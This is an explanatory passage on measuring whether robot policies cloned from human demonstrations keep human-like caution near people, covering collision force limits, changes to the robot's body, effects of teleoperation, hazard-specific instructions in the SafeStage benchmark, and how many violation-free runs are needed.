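With a stiffness k of 40,000 newtons per metre, the woman's 3 kg arm and mug produce 139 newtons, below the limit of 160. A 10 kg robot arm moving at the same speed produces 253 newtons. To stay within the limit, it would have to slow to about 0.25 m/s, which corresponds to a transfer ratio of about 1.4.

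A low ratio can also be harmless. If the same robot slows from 0.2 to 0.18 m/s, its ratio is 0.2, but the force would be only 126 newtons even if the robot didn't slow down.

According to *Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2026), a review of safety limits, the safe speed also rises in proportion to the area of contact, so halving the area of the gripper's edge would halve the safe speed.

Calculations like these need checking against real contacts. *Effect of Active and Passive Protective Soft Skins on Collision Forces* (2022) reports 2,250 collision measurements on three robots and calls on-site measurements indispensable. It also extends the standard's simplified formula to include the stiffness and thickness of a robot's padding, which made the formula's predictions more accurate.

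ISO/PAS 5672 (ISO, 2023) sets out methods for measuring force and pressure. It covers professional robots in industry and services but excludes consumer robots, although testers can use the methods for them where appropriate. It also does not cover friction, falls or how to identify hazards.

Force measurements can vary widely. In *Adaptive Collision Sensitivity for Efficient and Safe Human-Robot Collaboration*, a certified gauge recorded an average of 98 newtons with a standard deviation of 44, where the limit was 140 newtons. The researchers attribute the spread partly to how squarely the robot hit the gauge and when it received the stop command. They conclude that the contact was safe, but a reading one standard deviation above the average would be 142 newtons, which is over the limit. A test should therefore report the highest readings as well as the average.

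Instrumented crash-test dummies can measure injuries that a fixed gauge cannot, such as a blow to the head when a collision knocks someone over. But a dummy does not pull its arm away or try to catch itself as a person would. Neither device detects burns, so for the handover, a team could wrap the dummy's sleeve in absorbent paper and weigh the paper after each run to measure how much coffee landed on it.

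### Changing one property of the robot

*Embodiment Meets Environment* (2026) shows why a change of body needs to be tested separately. It evaluated one method for caregiving tasks, such as feeding, on several robot arms. Success fell from about 87% on the best arm to 75% on the two most restricted ones, while the share of safety and comfort constraints satisfied fell from 90% to 55%. The method works out constraints for each robot rather than copying them from people. The arms differed in several ways at once, so the results do not show which difference mattered most.

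A team could separate the effects by keeping the policy fixed and changing one property at a time.

| Property | Example of a change | What the robot would need to do |
|---|---|---|
| Mass | Bolt 2 kg to the forearm | Move more slowly where it could trap someone |
| Speed | Run the policy's actions 1.5 times as fast | Start slowing down earlier |
| Delay | Add 0.2 s between the camera and the motors | Leave 16 cm more room at 0.8 m/s |
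| Gripper | Replace soft fingers with hard, narrow ones | Slow down more near skin |

Most cloned policies have no input for the arm's mass. After the weight is added, such a policy would probably move the arm as before, so its transfer ratio would stay the same while the force on the gauge rose. That result would mean the policy still has the restraint, but it no longer suits the body. If the ratio fell, the added weight would have disrupted the behaviour. The team would also need to confirm that the motors can still follow their commands with the extra weight.

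Some properties interact, so the team still has to test the complete target robot. For example, a delay that is harmless at 0.4 m/s may be unsafe at 0.8 m/s, because the robot travels twice as far during the delay.

### Removing the demonstrator's reason

The woman may stop being careful before any training begins. If she passes the mug by remote control, it cannot burn her fingers, and she may also feel less responsible for the man. The team can find out by having her perform the same paired scenes by hand and by remote control. These figures are invented:

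| Who or what moves the mug | Slowing near the man | Ratio to the row above |
|---|---|---|
| The woman, by hand | 50% | |
| The woman, by remote control | 20% | 0.4 |
| The policy, on the same robot | 10% | 0.5 |
| The policy, on a heavier robot | 10% | 1.0 |

The overall transfer ratio is the product of the three ratios, 0.4 × 0.5 × 1.0 = 0.2. Of the 40 percentage points lost, 30 disappeared when the woman switched to remote control, so the team should improve the recordings first. A team that compared only the first and last rows would miss this and might blame the training or the new robot.

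Remote control also takes away her sense of touch and some of her view. That alone can change behaviour. When Avdiu and colleagues removed contact feedback, the grip on a simulated bulb more than tripled. The team could separate these effects by adding touch feedback while keeping her hands away from the mug.

Other sources of restraint require different changes, such as a lifting aid to remove the limit on strength or a long rest to remove fatigue.

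### Telling the robot about the hazard

If a policy has lost a restraint, stating it in the instruction might restore it. *SAFESTAGE* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with four policies on 97 simulated tasks. Some hazards are present at the start, some arise during the movement, and some remain at the end. In one task, the robot has to put a coffee can on a plate while a bottle stands on the can.

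Each policy made 30 runs per task with each of three kinds of instruction. The default instruction gave only the task, the generic one added a request to work safely, and the specific one described the hazard or the precaution. For the coffee can, the specific instruction was to move the bottle first.

| Instruction | Success | Safe success | Share of successes that were unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
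| Default | 33.7% | 9.8% | 70.8% |
| Generic | 33.7% | 10.1% | 70.0% |
| Specific | 22.0% | 5.9% | 73.2% |

The generic request hardly changed anything. Describing the hazard cut success by about a third, and an even larger share of the successes were unsafe. Unsafe final states fell from 52.1% to 45.7%, but violations during the movement rose from 67.9% to 77.9%.

Huang and colleagues found a similar trade-off with one policy. Adding a long list of safety rules to its prompt reduced its success rate from 43.9% to 6.9%, but the share of runs with a violation fell only from 71.8% to 65.1%. They suggest the effect may depend on how well the prompt fits the policy's training. These results weaken the case for relying on stated norms, at least with current robot policies, although shorter or more familiar wording might work better.

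Low violation rates also need to be read alongside task completion rates. GR00T N1.7 had the fewest unsafe final states of the four policies under the default instruction (39.3%), but it completed only 10.6% of its tasks. Luo and colleagues point out that the policy may rarely have reached the stage where it could leave an object in an unsafe place.

Every SafeStage scene contains a hazard, so the results do not give a transfer ratio. A team could add a matching scene with the bottle beside the can. If the policy moves the can the same way in both scenes, it is probably not using the bottle's position.

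### How many safe runs are enough

Serious harm should be rare, so a short test may not include any. If each run has a probability p of a violation, the chance of seeing none in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate still compatible with a clean test, at 95% confidence, is the one for which

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

With no violations in 300 runs, the true rate could still be about 1%. At that rate, the robot that makes 4,800 passes a day would commit about 48 violations daily. Showing that the rate is below one in a million would take about 3 million runs without a violation, or 625 days of work at the same pace.

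The formula assumes independent runs, but robot tests often repeat the same scene. Luo and colleagues ran each task ten times in each of three fixed scenes. Ten safe passes with the man in the same position provide less evidence of safety than ten with him in different positions.

Medical researchers face the same problem when they treat one patient several times. *Absence of Fluoride Varnish–Related Adverse Events in Caries Prevention Trials* reports no treatment-related harm, so its researchers could not estimate from the data how similar repeated treatments of one child were. They calculated the limit for correlations of 0, 0.5 and 1 instead. For robot tests, a standard correction divides the number of runs by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of runs per scene and r is their correlation. With 300 clean runs spread over 30 scenes, the results are:

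| Correlation within a scene | Effective number of runs | Highest plausible violation rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 1% |
| 0.5 | 55 | 5% |
| 1 | 30 | 10% |

A clean result is also weaker evidence if the checks miss violations. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, recommends asking how thoroughly a study looked for harm before drawing conclusions from zero events. If a monitor detects only half of all violations, 300 clean runs put the upper limit on the true violation rate at about 2%, not 1%. SafeStage's automatic checks caught 98.8% of the violations that people identified in 240 videos, though people can miss brief contacts on video.

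Measuring the transfer ratio takes far fewer runs because every run provides a speed and a distance. A team could use it to find lost restraints early, then run its longest tests in situations where the ratio is low or the measured force is high.

### Objections to the test

Simulators model contact poorly. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that their simulator does not fully capture damage, deformation, sensor noise or touch. A team can reduce the problem by measuring force on real equipment and using simulation mainly for distance, speed and timing. Basic checks also help. Enwerem and colleagues, for example, checked that a parcel falls when the simulated hand opens.

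Another objection is that researchers can only build scenes for hazards they have thought of. If nobody considers that a sleeve might catch on the gripper, no pair of scenes will include it. Cui and colleagues generate varied safety scenes automatically, and *Virtual Adversarial Humans finding Hazards in Robot Workplaces* (2021) uses simulated people to look for dangers. Both approaches can find unexpected combinations, but someone still has to program what counts as harm, and a simulator that does not model heat cannot detect a burn.

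The demonstrators could help fill this gap by watching recordings of the robot and pressing a button whenever they would have slowed down or stopped. The team could then turn those moments into new pairs of scenes, including ones for precautions the demonstrators never thought to mention.

People do not always act safely either. Huang and colleagues found that human operators sometimes bumped into fixtures and put objects down hard. A robot that perfectly copied a careless waiter would have a transfer ratio of 1 but could still burn customers.

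The ratio can also undervalue careful people. In the earlier glass experiment by Lastrico and colleagues, one volunteer moved even the dry glasses cautiously. If someone carries every mug at 0.3 m/s, whether or not anyone is nearby, their relative change is zero, so the ratio is undefined. Yet a robot that copied this pace would move past the man more slowly than one that perfectly copied the woman's slowing from 0.8 to 0.4 m/s. The test should therefore report actual speeds, distances and forces next to every ratio, and use injury limits to decide whether the robot passes the test.
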